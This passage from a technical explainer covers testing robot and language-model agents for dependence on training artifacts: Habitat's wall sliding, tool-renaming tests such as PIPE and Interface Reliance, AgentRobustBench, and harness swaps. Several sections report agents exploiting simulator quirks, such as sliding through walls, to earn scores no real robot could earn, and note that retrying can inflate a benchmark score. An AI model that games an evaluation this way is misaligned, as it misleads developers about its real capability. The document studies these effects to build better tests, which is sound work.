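The products add up to 2,800. The squared differences add up to 4,000 for the simulation and 2,320 for the robot, so SRCC = 2,800 / √(4,000 × 2,320) = 0.92. There is also one *rank reversal*, since E beats D in simulation but loses to it on the robot.

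### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues used two scores, the success rate and SPL (success weighted by path length), which measures path efficiency. In SPL, a failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken.

They first ran Habitat much as a public competition did in 2019. The SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. When the policies were ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs changed order between the replica and the lab. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success on the robot varied widely, so the simulated success rate could not separate good policies from poor ones.

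The researchers traced much of the problem to collisions. When a simulated robot drove into an obstacle, Habitat slid it along the surface. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line ran through the wall. Agents learned to exploit this and earned a high SPL for routes that no robot could drive. The LoCoBot's bump sensors make it stop on contact. Sliding gives people smooth control of a simulated character, and other simulators, such as MINOS and DeepMind Lab, also had it on by default.

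Next, the researchers searched for the simulator settings with the highest SRCC. They kept the policies and the robot results fixed, and tried sliding on and off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had sliding off and no movement error:

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Rank reversals by SPL, out of 36 pairs | 9 | 5 |

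The competition settings also had no movement error, and the robot's size, camera and turning angle were the same in both columns. The columns differ only in sliding, so sliding accounts for the whole improvement. Adding movement error did not raise the correlation, perhaps because the error model did not match the real robot. The new coefficients are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations using the same nine policies and lab that produced the reported result.

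Each policy's score shows how much it gained from sliding. Three of the nine policies trained with sliding on, and the other six, which trained with it off, can serve as rough references.

| Camera input | Sliding in training | Movement error in training | SPL on robot | SPL in replica, sliding on | SPL in replica, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | On | None | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
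| Estimated depth | On | None | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | On | None | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth | Off | Half | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | Off | Full | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | Off | Half | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | Off | Full | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | Off | Half | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | Off | Full | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Switching sliding off in the replica lowered the scores of the three policies trained with sliding by an average of 0.20, and those of the other six by 0.13. Since both groups dropped, much of the drop comes from the task being harder. A robot that stops at every collision has to turn and recover. The policies trained with sliding also dropped more between the replica with sliding on and the physical robot, by 0.16 compared with 0.08 for the other six. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training with sliding,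 because the two groups also trained with different amounts of movement error.

In the lab, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 and the other six averaged 0.55, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously on a real robot. Their study gives much stronger evidence that sliding distorted the comparison between policies than that it made the policies themselves fail.

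### A public codebase that left sliding on

Turning sliding off became common practice after this study, but Habitat still left it on by default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) checked six public codebases and found that five turned it off. The sixth, for FGPrompt, left it on. FGPrompt navigates to the place shown in a photograph, and its reported success rate was 92% with a small network trained only by reinforcement learning. This was close to the 94% achieved by DEBiT, a much larger system whose vision network was first trained to compare pairs of images.

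Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs under identical conditions, once with sliding and once without, and measured success in simulation:

| Design | Trained and tested with sliding | Trained with, tested without | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPrompt | 83.6% | 54.6% | 31.7% |
| DEBiT | 90.5% | 59.5% | 81.7% |

The middle column shows how the unchanged policies performed after the shortcut was removed. Both lost about 30 percentage points. The extra difficulty explains only a small part of DEBiT's drop, because a version trained without sliding reached 81.7%. In most of the FGPrompt agent's failures, it ran out of time far from the goal while stuck against an obstacle, probably because it had learned to slide past obstacles.

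When tested without sliding, FGPrompt's design still did better if it had trained with sliding. Agents that trained without sliding kept getting stuck and seldom saw the goal, so they had little chance to learn what reaching it looked like. An artifact can therefore inflate a policy's score and also help the policy learn something real. Training the agent that had learned with sliding further, with sliding off, raised its success from 54.6% to 65.7%.

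### High correlations and constant drops

In the invented set, the SRCC is 0.92 even though policy E loses a third of its score on the robot. This one exception lowers the SRCC only slightly because the other four policies follow the same trend. A developer choosing by highest simulated score would pick E, the only policy whose score depends on the simulator.

Measures based on rank can miss E too. *SimFoundry* (2026) and several other recent papers report the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy whose order relative to it changes on the robot, and takes the largest difference between its robot score and theirs. The tester then averages these differences over all policies. D and E change order and differ by 10 points on the robot, so the violation is (10 + 10) / 5 = 4 points. If E had scored 71 on the robot, the violation would be zero, even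 though E would still have lost 19 points. Testers therefore also need to check each policy's transfer gap, starting with the best policy in simulation.

A drop shared by all policies looks alarming but may mean little. Dim light or a worn gearbox could lower every robot score in the set by 10 points without any policy exploiting anything. The SRCC would still be 0.92, because subtracting the averages removes any constant. But policies trained in the same simulator might also all use the same quirk to the same extent. If a reference policy not trained in that simulator also loses 10 points, the robot's version of the task is probably harder. If it loses nothing, the simulator-trained policies may be relying on a quirk.

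Simulation can also underestimate real success. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policies on each of two tasks, both in a reconstructed scene and on the robot. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case, but the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, and the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the robot. However, a random ordering of three policies would be right one time in six.

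### Learning where the simulator is accurate

A developer can run fewer robot trials by finding out which behaviours the simulator reproduces well. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, call this the transferability approach. They used a four-legged robot whose eight motors swing back and forth in a pattern set by two numbers, and scored each gait by the distance covered in 10 seconds. An evolutionary search in simulation found gaits that covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but 411 millimetres on the robot.

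Because only two numbers varied, the researchers could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials each on the robot and in simulation. The simulated map had four peaks, but the real one had only one important peak. One region of gaits did well on both maps, and there the simulated and real movements looked alike. Elsewhere, the simulator was inaccurate mainly where the feet slipped or the robot was often off balance.

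Nobody can run thousands of robot trials for every new task, so the method estimates the simulator's accuracy from about ten:

1. Describe each simulated gait by the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
2. Run one gait on the robot and measure how far its path departs from the simulated path.
3. Predict the mismatch for untested gaits by averaging the measured mismatches, with more weight on gaits whose descriptions are similar.
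4. Search for gaits that travel far in simulation and have a low predicted mismatch. Every 20 generations, run the most unusual of the 40 candidates on the robot and update the predictions.
5. After 200 generations, choose the gait that travels farthest among those with an acceptable predicted mismatch.

The chosen gaits covered similar distances in simulation and on the robot. They also beat the gaits from every alternative the researchers tried, including a search that ran 20 trials directly on the robot. They fell short of the best possible gait, which covers about 1,500 millimetres.

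Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where a simulator fails is easier than learning the robot's physics. For example, some simulated robots leap unrealistically when they hit the ground, and a simple limit on body height is enough to rule out those gaits. Testers could use the same predictions to decide which finished policies most need a robot trial. But a neural network that reacts to camera images has far more possible behaviours than a gait with two settings, and ten trials would cover few of them. The description of each behaviour also has to include whatever the quirk affects, since body height would not reveal that a robot slides along walls.

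### Scoring recorded robot movements

Zhang and colleagues predict transfer without running the new policy on the robot. They train a second neural network in the same simulations as the policy. Given the current state and the motor command, this *probabilistic dynamics model* assigns a probability to each possible change in state. They then score how well it predicts what happened in about 500 recordings of a real robot hand turning a block.

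The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. An outcome assigned a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one assigned 1% scores 4.6. A low score means that the simulations prepared the model well for the real hand, and the researchers assume that the same is true of the policy.

They tested this on policies saved at different stages of three training runs, with 20 attempts each on the hand:

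| Training run | Prediction score (lower is better) | Average successful rotations on the hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7, then 61.6, then 59.4 | 1.55, then 3.35, then 3.95 |
| 2 | 58.6, then 58.8 | 3.75, then 3.70 |
| 3 | 73.7, then 59.0, then 63.0 | 1.90, then 3.15, then 2.55 |

The score correctly showed that most of the improvement in the first run came early. It also indicated the decline at the end of the third run, although a decline of that size could easily be chance. It was less reliable for choosing between finished policies. Two earlier policies had almost identical scores, 59.5 and 59.4, but averaged 16.5 and 30.7 rotations.

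A more basic weakness of the method, as a test for artifact dependence, is that it checks whether the simulations resemble recordings of other policies. If none of the recorded robots touched a wall, a simulator that lets robots slide along walls could get a good score, and so could every policy that had learned to slide.

A more cautious way to save trials is to still run the policy on the robot a few times. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to calculate a confidence interval for the policy's real-world score. This saved 20–25% of the hardware trials, but it doesn't help when simulation and reality differ too much.

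### Manipulation benchmarks in 2026

Several benchmarks from 2026 report high correlations between simulated and real results for robot arms that handle objects. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking things up with 752 real trials from RoboArena, a shared robot evaluation project, and found a correlation of 0.96. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. Prediction is harder when other objects partly hide the target. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which tested this, the correlation across five policies was 0.79, although the policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in real trials.

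Simulated and real results may correlate on one score but not on another. *MANIGUARD* (2026) ran three policies in four matched settings and found a correlation of 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The simulator still reproduced some unsafe behaviour, as one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the robot.

Noise can also lower a correlation. *RoboWorld* (2026), which replaces the physics engine with a neural network, matched real rankings more closely as the number of trials grew. Real trials are usually scarcer than simulated ones. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies at four levels of unfamiliarity, with 100 simulated trials but only 20 real ones for each configuration. With 20 trials, one extra success changes the score by 5 percentage points.

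These figures are hard to compare because they correlate different things. Kadian and colleagues had one pair of scores for each policy. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task, because four methods on one task give unstable rankings. Pooling can hide bad predictions when some tasks are much easier than others. Suppose two methods score 90 and 80 on an easy task in simulation, but 80 and 90 on the robot. On a hard task they score 20 and 10 in simulation, but 10 and 20 on the robot. The correlation over all four pairs is 0.96, even though the simulated scores rank the two methods in the wrong order on both tasks.

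X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) measures the correlation between real and simulated results across tasks, using a single policy. The company trained the policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, only on real demonstrations and ran it on eight tasks with a real robot and in simulated copies. For the five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour, the correlation in success rate was 0.96. It fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks, such as sliding a ring onto a rod, were included. With a score that gives credit for partial progress, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.84, and the report's abstract quotes the 0.84. These correlations measure how well the simulator predicts which tasks this policy does worse on, not whether it would rank different policies correctly.

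The policy had never seen the simulator in training, so it could not have learned the simulator's quirks, and its lower success rates there point to faults in the simulation. The company had tuned the simulated arms to follow the real ones to within millimetres, but handling objects still went differently. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in all real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon at the first try, but the simulated one often needed many tries. The success rate gave little indication of this difference, as with the faulty drawers that policies pushed until they stayed shut. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones. In simulation, a failed try could fold the legs of the glasses, which left the policy in a situation it had never met.

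## Rewriting the tool interface of a language-model agent

A tester can change a language-model agent's software much more easily than a robot's surroundings, for example by renaming every tool without changing the tools' underlying code. An agent that has learned what each tool is for should do about as well as before. If it has only memorised which words to produce, its score will drop sharply.

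### How to rename tools without changing the task

Suppose the airline agent has three tools. A tester could give them two new sets of names:

| Description, which stays the same | Name in training | Synonym | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns every available flight with its price | `search_flights` | `find_flights` | `z1` |
| Books one flight for one customer | `book_flight` | `reserve_flight` | `z2` |
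| Cancels one booking | `cancel_booking` | `revoke_booking` | `z3` |

A synonym still hints at what the tool does. A symbol gives no hint, so the agent has to use the description. The test has five steps:

1. Put a small program, called a wrapper, between the agent and the tools. The wrapper replaces the old names with the new ones in everything the agent receives. When the agent calls a new name, the wrapper translates it back, so the same code runs as before.
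2. Make the wrapper reject the old names and return an error.
3. Leave the descriptions, customer requests, starting data and grader alone.
4. Send a fixed series of correct calls through both interfaces, and check that the databases end up identical.
5. Run the agent on the same tasks with the old and the new names. Do the same with a reference policy, ideally the same model before it trained on these tools.

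The rewritten interface must reject the old tool names. An agent that has memorised `search_flights` may call it even when the instructions list only `find_flights`. If the old name still works, the agent finishes the task and its transfer gap is zero, even though it ignored the new names.

The same wrapper can change the order or format of the tools, but each change needs its own run. If training always listed the tools in the order the task needs them, the tester can shuffle the list. To change the format, the tester might rename the field that holds a tool's inputs from `args` to `arguments` and update the instructions to match.

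Automatically replacing tool names can also remove other information from the instructions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, built such wrappers for a test called PIPE. In the crafting game TextCraft, one of their environments, the commands include "get" and "inventory". The wrapper replaced these words with symbols, so the instructions said that the agent could "z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment". The word "inventory" also described where objects come from, so replacing it removed that information along with the command name. A small Gemma 3 model with no training on TextCraft scored 42 with the original names, 43 with synonyms and 24 with symbols, so the symbols probably made the task harder. To avoid this, the wrapper should replace a word only where it identifies a tool.

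### PIPE in 16 environments

Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to six environments from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, two collections of agent tasks that include online shopping, household chores described in text, database queries and Wordle. Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the original meaning. Some rewrites change labels instead of tools. In AgentBench's household environment, for example, the labels for the agent's reasoning and its chosen action changed from "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" to "THINK" and "MOVE".

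The researchers wanted to know what agents learn from a common kind of supervised fine-tuning, in which a strong model works through many tasks and another model learns to imitate the records. The records and the later evaluation usually share an interface, so the second model could do well by reproducing familiar commands. AgentLM is a family of Llama 2 models that learned from such records of AgentBench tasks, as did a related model, Agent-FLAN. The largest losses came in WebShop, a simulated shop with two tools, "search" and "click", where the score reflects how well the chosen product matches the request:

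| Model | Fine-tuned on AgentBench records | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | Yes | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | Yes | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70b | Yes | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

AgentLM-14b's score on a shopping task fell by 93% when the actions "search" and "click" were renamed "query" and "select". GPT-3.5 scored higher with the new names than with the old ones, so the renaming had not broken the task.

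The result for GPT-5-mini is harder to explain. It kept most of its score with synonyms but almost none with symbols, even though the researchers had not fine-tuned it on WebShop. Two older models could still do the task with the same symbols, but the symbols may have added a difficulty unrelated to memorised names. The synonym column is therefore better evidence that AgentLM depends on the original names. Synonyms may also add difficulty in some versions of the shop. In AgentGym's WebShop, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 21.9 to 6.7 with synonyms, although it never called an old name.

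The GPT models are also imperfect references for AgentLM, because they differ from it in much more than this fine-tuning. The AgentGym experiments have a better comparison. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models themselves, and tested each one before and after. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Environment | Fine-tuned | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
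| WebShop | No | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop | Yes | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | No | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| SciWorld | Yes | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | No | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| ALFWorld | Yes | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

In WebShop, the fine-tuned model kept almost all of its improvement under the new names. In SciWorld, synonyms lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 19 points and the original model's by 5. The extra loss of about 14 points suggests that the fine-tuned model relied on the old names, though it still scored higher than the original.

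In ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised the model's score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 10.5 points with synonyms and 14.5 points with symbols. A developer who tested only the original interface would have picked the fine-tuned model, which does worse on the other two. With 200 tasks, the 5-point gain could easily be due to chance, but the losses are less likely to be.

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they have to learn many tools from limited examples. This fits SciWorld, with 26 commands, and ALFWorld, with 13. It doesn't explain why AgentLM collapsed in WebShop, which has only two tools, or why renaming did little extra damage to the fine-tuned agents in Weather, which has 19. The amount of training data may matter more. AgentGym has 3,930 WebShop records and AgentBench has 351, but the models trained on them also differ.

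The smaller environments add little evidence either way, since Movie and Weather have only 20 tasks each. In its conference abstract, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* claims only that this kind of training can increase reliance on the training interface, with sharp losses in several environments. The earlier preprint said the training "substantially amplifies" such shortcuts.

### Agents that kept using the old names

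The records of failed runs show that agents lost some of the points by repeating an old command after an error message had given them the new one. In one WebShop task, "click" had become "press". The agent called "click", was told that this was invalid and to use "press", and then called "click" again. An ALFWorld agent likewise repeated "go to" after being told to use "navigate to".

Gu and colleagues counted calls to the old names. In SciWorld with synonyms, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B made an average of 13.2 such calls per task, compared with 0.15 before fine-tuning. In WebShop it made 4.0 per task with synonyms and 0.09 with symbols. Its score there fell from 85.8 to 50.6 with synonyms and to 75.0 with symbols. Perhaps "press" is similar enough to "click" to make the model use the old name, while `z2` is not. Synonyms can therefore be the harsher test, so it makes sense to run both.

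Models can also bring conventions from their general training. In the database environment SQLGym, the rewrite replaced "sql", the usual label for a block of database code, with "query" or a symbol. GPT-4o-mini still used the old label about once per task, without any fine-tuning on SQLGym. Its score fell only slightly, from 14.0 to 12.5 and 13.5 under the two replacements. Agents there normally get only one attempt, so the score would probably have fallen further if the wrapper had rejected the old label every time. Before running any agent, a tester should send a few old-style calls by hand to make sure they fail.

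### Measuring preference with Interface Reliance

An agent may favour familiar names even when it can manage without them. To measure this, Gu and colleagues list each tool under both its old name and a synonym, and let both names work. For each task k, they count the calls to old names, oldₖ, and to new names, newₖ. *Interface Reliance*, or IR, over K tasks is

IR = exp[(1/K) × Σ log((oldₖ + α) / (newₖ + α))].

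The constant α prevents division by zero, and the main results use α = 1. Averaging the logarithms and then undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the ratios. An IR of 1 means no preference on average, and an IR above 1 means that the agent favours the old names. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Calls to old names | Calls to new names | Ratio with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10/2 = 5 |
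| 4 | 0 | 5/1 = 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3/3 = 1 |

The product of the ratios is 25, so IR is the cube root of 25, or about 2.9.

An ordinary average would be 3.7 here, but it can mislead badly when agents keep using the first name they try. In some tasks in BabyAI, a grid world, GPT-3.5 made 20 calls to old names and none to new ones, while in others it made a single call, to a new name. The ratios for these two cases are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, almost all of it from the longer task, while their geometric mean is 3.2.

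The order of the list could also affect the choice, so the researchers run every evaluation twice, once with the old names first and once with the new names first. Suppose an agent always uses whichever name comes first and makes ten calls per task. Its ratio is 11 in one run and 1/11 in the other, and the geometric mean of the two is 1.

Fine-tuning raised IR sharply in some environments. In SciWorld, it rose from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, AgentLM-70b had an IR of 9.9, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5.

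These IR values are not comparable between environments, because they depend on the number of calls per task. With α = 1, an agent that uses only old names has an IR of 2 if each task takes one call, and 21 if each takes 20. IR also depends on α. In ALFWorld, AgentLM-70b's IR rises to 16.0 with α = 0.5 and falls to 6.2 with α = 2.

### Preferring a name and needing it

AgentLM-70b had an IR of 0.93 in WebShop, so it showed no preference for the old names. Yet its score fell from 50.2 to 2.3 in the renaming test, where only the synonyms worked. IR measures which name an agent chooses when it has a choice, not how well it performs without the old names. Seeing the familiar names in the instructions may have helped the agent even when it called the synonyms. It may also have made few valid calls of either kind, since a task with no calls counts as a ratio of 1. Testers should report the number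 of calls and the success rate next to IR.

GPT-3.5 shows the opposite pattern in OperatingSystem, where agents type commands into a Linux computer. Its IR was 2.7, so it clearly favoured original names such as "bash" over synonyms such as "exec". But it didn't need the original names, since its score rose from 34.0 to 34.7 with synonyms and to 43.8 with symbols. Only the renaming test can establish artifact dependence, though IR can help explain the result.

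Both measures can change during training. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the AgentBench records and tested it after each one. In the database environment, early training raised the score with the original names, lowered it with new names and increased IR. Later passes reversed much of the drop with new names. In a similar SciWorld experiment, the gap between the scores with original and new names never closed. A developer who selects the version that scores best on the original interface could easily choose one that depends heavily on that interface.

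### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

The fine-tuned agents in PIPE all learned by imitation. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They wrote 12 tools for looking up details of places in Beijing, such as coordinates, phone numbers and ticket prices. They replaced the places' real names with random strings so that the model had to use the tools. They trained the agents on 6,050 questions and tested them on 880 questions about other places.

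Lv and colleagues then changed the interface, renaming one tool at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training:

| Change | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Adult-price tool: name reworded | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Adult-price tool: "1" added to the name | 29.2 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Adult-price tool: random identifier | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
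| Distance tool: random identifier | 22.5 | 60.2 | 87.8 |
| Input field: `args` becomes `arguments` | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Results: "location:" becomes "location is" | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |

The two format changes made almost no difference. The smallest name change, from `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, gave the clearest sign of dependence. It lowered the supervised agent's score by 15 points, while neither the untrained model nor the agent trained by reinforcement learning lost a full point. Rewording the whole name, to `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, lowered the supervised agent's score by only 4 points. As with "click" and "press", a new name that resembles the old one may be more likely to trigger the behavior learned with the old name.

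With random identifiers, the supervised agent lost 22 points on the distance tool, or 27% of its accuracy. The untrained model lost 23%, so much of the supervised agent's loss may arise because a tool with a meaningless name is harder to use. The agent trained by reinforcement learning lost only 4%.

Lv and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches agents to use the descriptions, because a wrong call lowers their reward. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one base model and one small set of tools. On the adult-price tool, a random identifier lowered both agents' scores by similar amounts, 12 and 15 points. The researchers also write that agents become less robust as training continues, but not every test shows this. With a random identifier on the distance tool, the supervised agent kept 68% of its accuracy after 200 training steps and 73% after 800.

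### When tools return errors or nothing

Lv and colleagues also changed what the tools returned, while keeping an alternative tool available. When the adult-price tool returned nothing, the supervised agent answered 45.8% of questions correctly and the agent trained by reinforcement learning answered 50.0%. When the tool returned an error that named the alternative, the supervised agent answered 48.9% correctly and the reinforcement-learning agent 88.5%.

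The transcripts show the same difference. In one, a call to the distance tool failed with a message that mode 3 was now required. The agent trained by reinforcement learning repeated the call with mode 3. The supervised agent, which had learned from records in which every call succeeded, looked up a phone number instead. When the researchers later added altered records to its training, including some with failed calls and renamed tools, it recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on their hardest tests.

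These are tests of artifact dependence if the contract allows a tool to fail and name its replacement. In that case, tools that never fail are an artifact of the implementation, and changing that behavior is fair. If the contract guarantees working tools, the failures create a different task.

Some of the other tests change the task under almost any contract. One changed the price tool's discount from 50% to 90%. Another swapped the inputs and outputs of the lookup tools, so that a tool that had found a name from a phone number now found the number from the name. The supervised agent's accuracy fell to 39.7% and the other agent's to 43.6%. These tests measure whether an agent follows new documentation, so an agent can fail them without having relied on anything outside the original contract.

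To check that the results did not come from artificial tool outputs, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese map provider. They collected new training and test data from it and retrained both agents. As before, the agent trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its accuracy under new names and followed redirections, while the supervised agent often ignored redirections. Both did worse when the tool returned nothing. Because the agents were retrained on the real service's data, this does not show whether an agent trained only with simulated tools would work with real ones.

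### What AgentRobustBench tests

Few of the 22 changes in AgentRobustBench can reveal artifact dependence. Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark from 199 single-step tasks in five existing benchmarks, which they turned into 3,522 altered tasks:

| Heading in the benchmark | What changes | Typical loss in accuracy, in points | Does the task change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (4 types) | Typos in the request, or new wording for the request, tool descriptions or argument descriptions | Under 5 | Usually not |
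| Action (6 types) | Extra tools appear, some with the same name as the correct one | 10 to 20 | Yes, the agent has to rule out new tools |
| Reward (6 types) | A rival tool appears with a different advertised cost or speed, often with a request for the cheapest or fastest | About 40 | Yes, the choice of tool now depends on new information |
| Transition (6 types) | The first call fails, for example with a timeout | About 30 | Yes, unless the contract allows failures |

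Only two of the changes, rewording the tool descriptions and rewording the argument descriptions, affect the interface alone. Even these need checking, because rewording can change the meaning. GPT-5.4 rated a sample of the rewrites for equivalence on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.98 for tools and 4.72 for arguments. One argument description had changed from "standard deviation" to "variance measure". Variance is the square of standard deviation, so an agent following the new description could supply the wrong number.

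None of the 22 changes simply renames a tool. The two closest ones rename the correct tool but keep its old name in the list as a wrong answer. In one task, the correct tool changes from `mutation_type.find` to `mut_type.find`, and another tool takes the original name. An agent that calls the old name therefore gets the task wrong, whereas PIPE's wrapper rejects old names, so an agent can notice the error and try again. These two changes caused the largest losses under the reward heading.

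The transition tests give credit only if the agent makes a correct call after the failure. That is sensible after a timeout, but one of the errors is "401 Unauthorized", which means the agent's credentials are invalid or expired. Repeating the call would not normally fix this, so an agent could reasonably stop and tell the user, but it would score zero.

The baseline is also a problem, because testing for dependence on a training interface requires comparing that interface with a different one. The benchmark's baseline is its 199 original tasks, which are separate from the data that trained ToolRL, one of the main model families it tests. A drop from the original to the altered tasks therefore shows how well these models cope with disruption in general, but gives little evidence of whether they rely on the tools they trained with.

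The benchmark measures general robustness, and even strong models score much lower on its altered tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 70.9% on the original tasks to 50.2% on the altered ones, and the best average on altered tasks was 52.9%, from Qwen3-14B. Larger models were not reliably better. LoopTool's 32-billion-parameter version beat its 8-billion version on the original tasks, 77.9% to 71.4%, but lost more when the first call failed (39.6 points compared with 29.6).

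One comparison supports Lv and colleagues' finding about errors. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with supervised learning lost 57.7 points when its first call failed, while its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning lost 31.5. Each lost only about 2 points under the observation changes.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove these weaknesses through training, with a method called ToolRL-DR. They kept ToolRL's reinforcement learning unchanged but replaced its roughly 4,000 ordinary examples with altered ones, covering every type of alteration except failed calls. Accuracy on the original tasks stayed about the same, at 64.3% compared with 63.8%, and accuracy on the altered tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%. The accuracy loss from failed calls still shrank, from 31.5 to 23.1 points.

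The researchers attribute that last improvement to persistence. The agent gave up without another call in 34% of failed attempts, down from 47%. But the scoring rewards almost any correct retry, so an agent could raise its score just by retrying more often, without considering what the error meant.

They also tested how far the training carries over to a kind of change it did not include. Training on only observation and action changes raised accuracy on reward changes from 18.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included reward changes. Nearly two-thirds of the total rise from 18.8% to 30.3% therefore came from including reward changes in training.

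## Replacing the harness around a language-model agent

Developers often replace an agent's whole harness, for example when they move a coding agent from one company's product to another's. This changes so much at once that a lower score afterwards could have many causes, whereas a wrapper that renames tools leaves the rest of the agent's software unchanged.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three coding-agent harnesses that differ in almost every part. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and tool definitions with every step, OpenCode sends 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. mini-SWE-agent's only tool runs shell commands, so the model edits files through the shell, while the other two have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Claude Code and OpenCode condense a long history, but mini-SWE-agent keeps everything and ends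 the attempt once the history no longer fits. If a single response reaches its length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode does not.

### Changing one part at a time

To find which part of the harness caused a drop in performance, the tester moves from the old harness to the new one in steps, changing one part at a time and running the same tasks at each step. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divide a harness into five parts: the standing instructions, the tool interface, the format of tool results, history handling, and the workflow. They wrote three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. From these they picked 18 in which every pair of versions from two different parts appears together exactly twice.

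The 18 harnesses were used for training, but a tester could use a similar set to estimate each part's average effect without running all 243 combinations. The estimates can mislead when two parts interact, so the tester should confirm a large effect by changing that part alone. The tester also has to check what each version of a part contains. Two of the three tool interfaces both rename the tools and add decoys that do nothing, so a drop in performance could come from the new names or the decoys.

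The developers of the language model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) found the parts of commercial harnesses too tightly coupled to vary one at a time, so they built small harnesses with interchangeable parts instead.

Liu and Han traced one drop in performance to a likely cause, a limit on response length. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the model Qwen3.8-27B solved 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, but only 70.1% in OpenCode. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended when a response hit the length limit, and 33 of those failed. The researchers took the 73 tasks on which OpenCode had ever hit this limit and ran each one twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That increase could be due to chance, but it fits the explanation. If the explanation is right, the model did worse in OpenCode because it wrote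 long responses, which need not have anything to do with the harness it was trained in.

### Testing two models in two harnesses

Suppose a developer trained model A in harness H0 and now wants to run it in H1. Model B never trained in H0 and serves as the reference policy. Each row of this invented table is a possible result:

| | A in H0 | A in H1 | B in H0 | B in H1 | Extra loss for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
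| H1 is a better harness | 60 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| H1 is a harder harness | 60 | 45 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| A depends on H0 | 60 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

The last column subtracts B's transfer gap from A's:

extra loss = (A in H0 − A in H1) − (B in H0 − B in H1).

A developer who tested only A would see a drop in both of the lower rows and could not tell the two rows apart. As in the renaming test, the best choice for B is usually the version of A from before it trained in H0.

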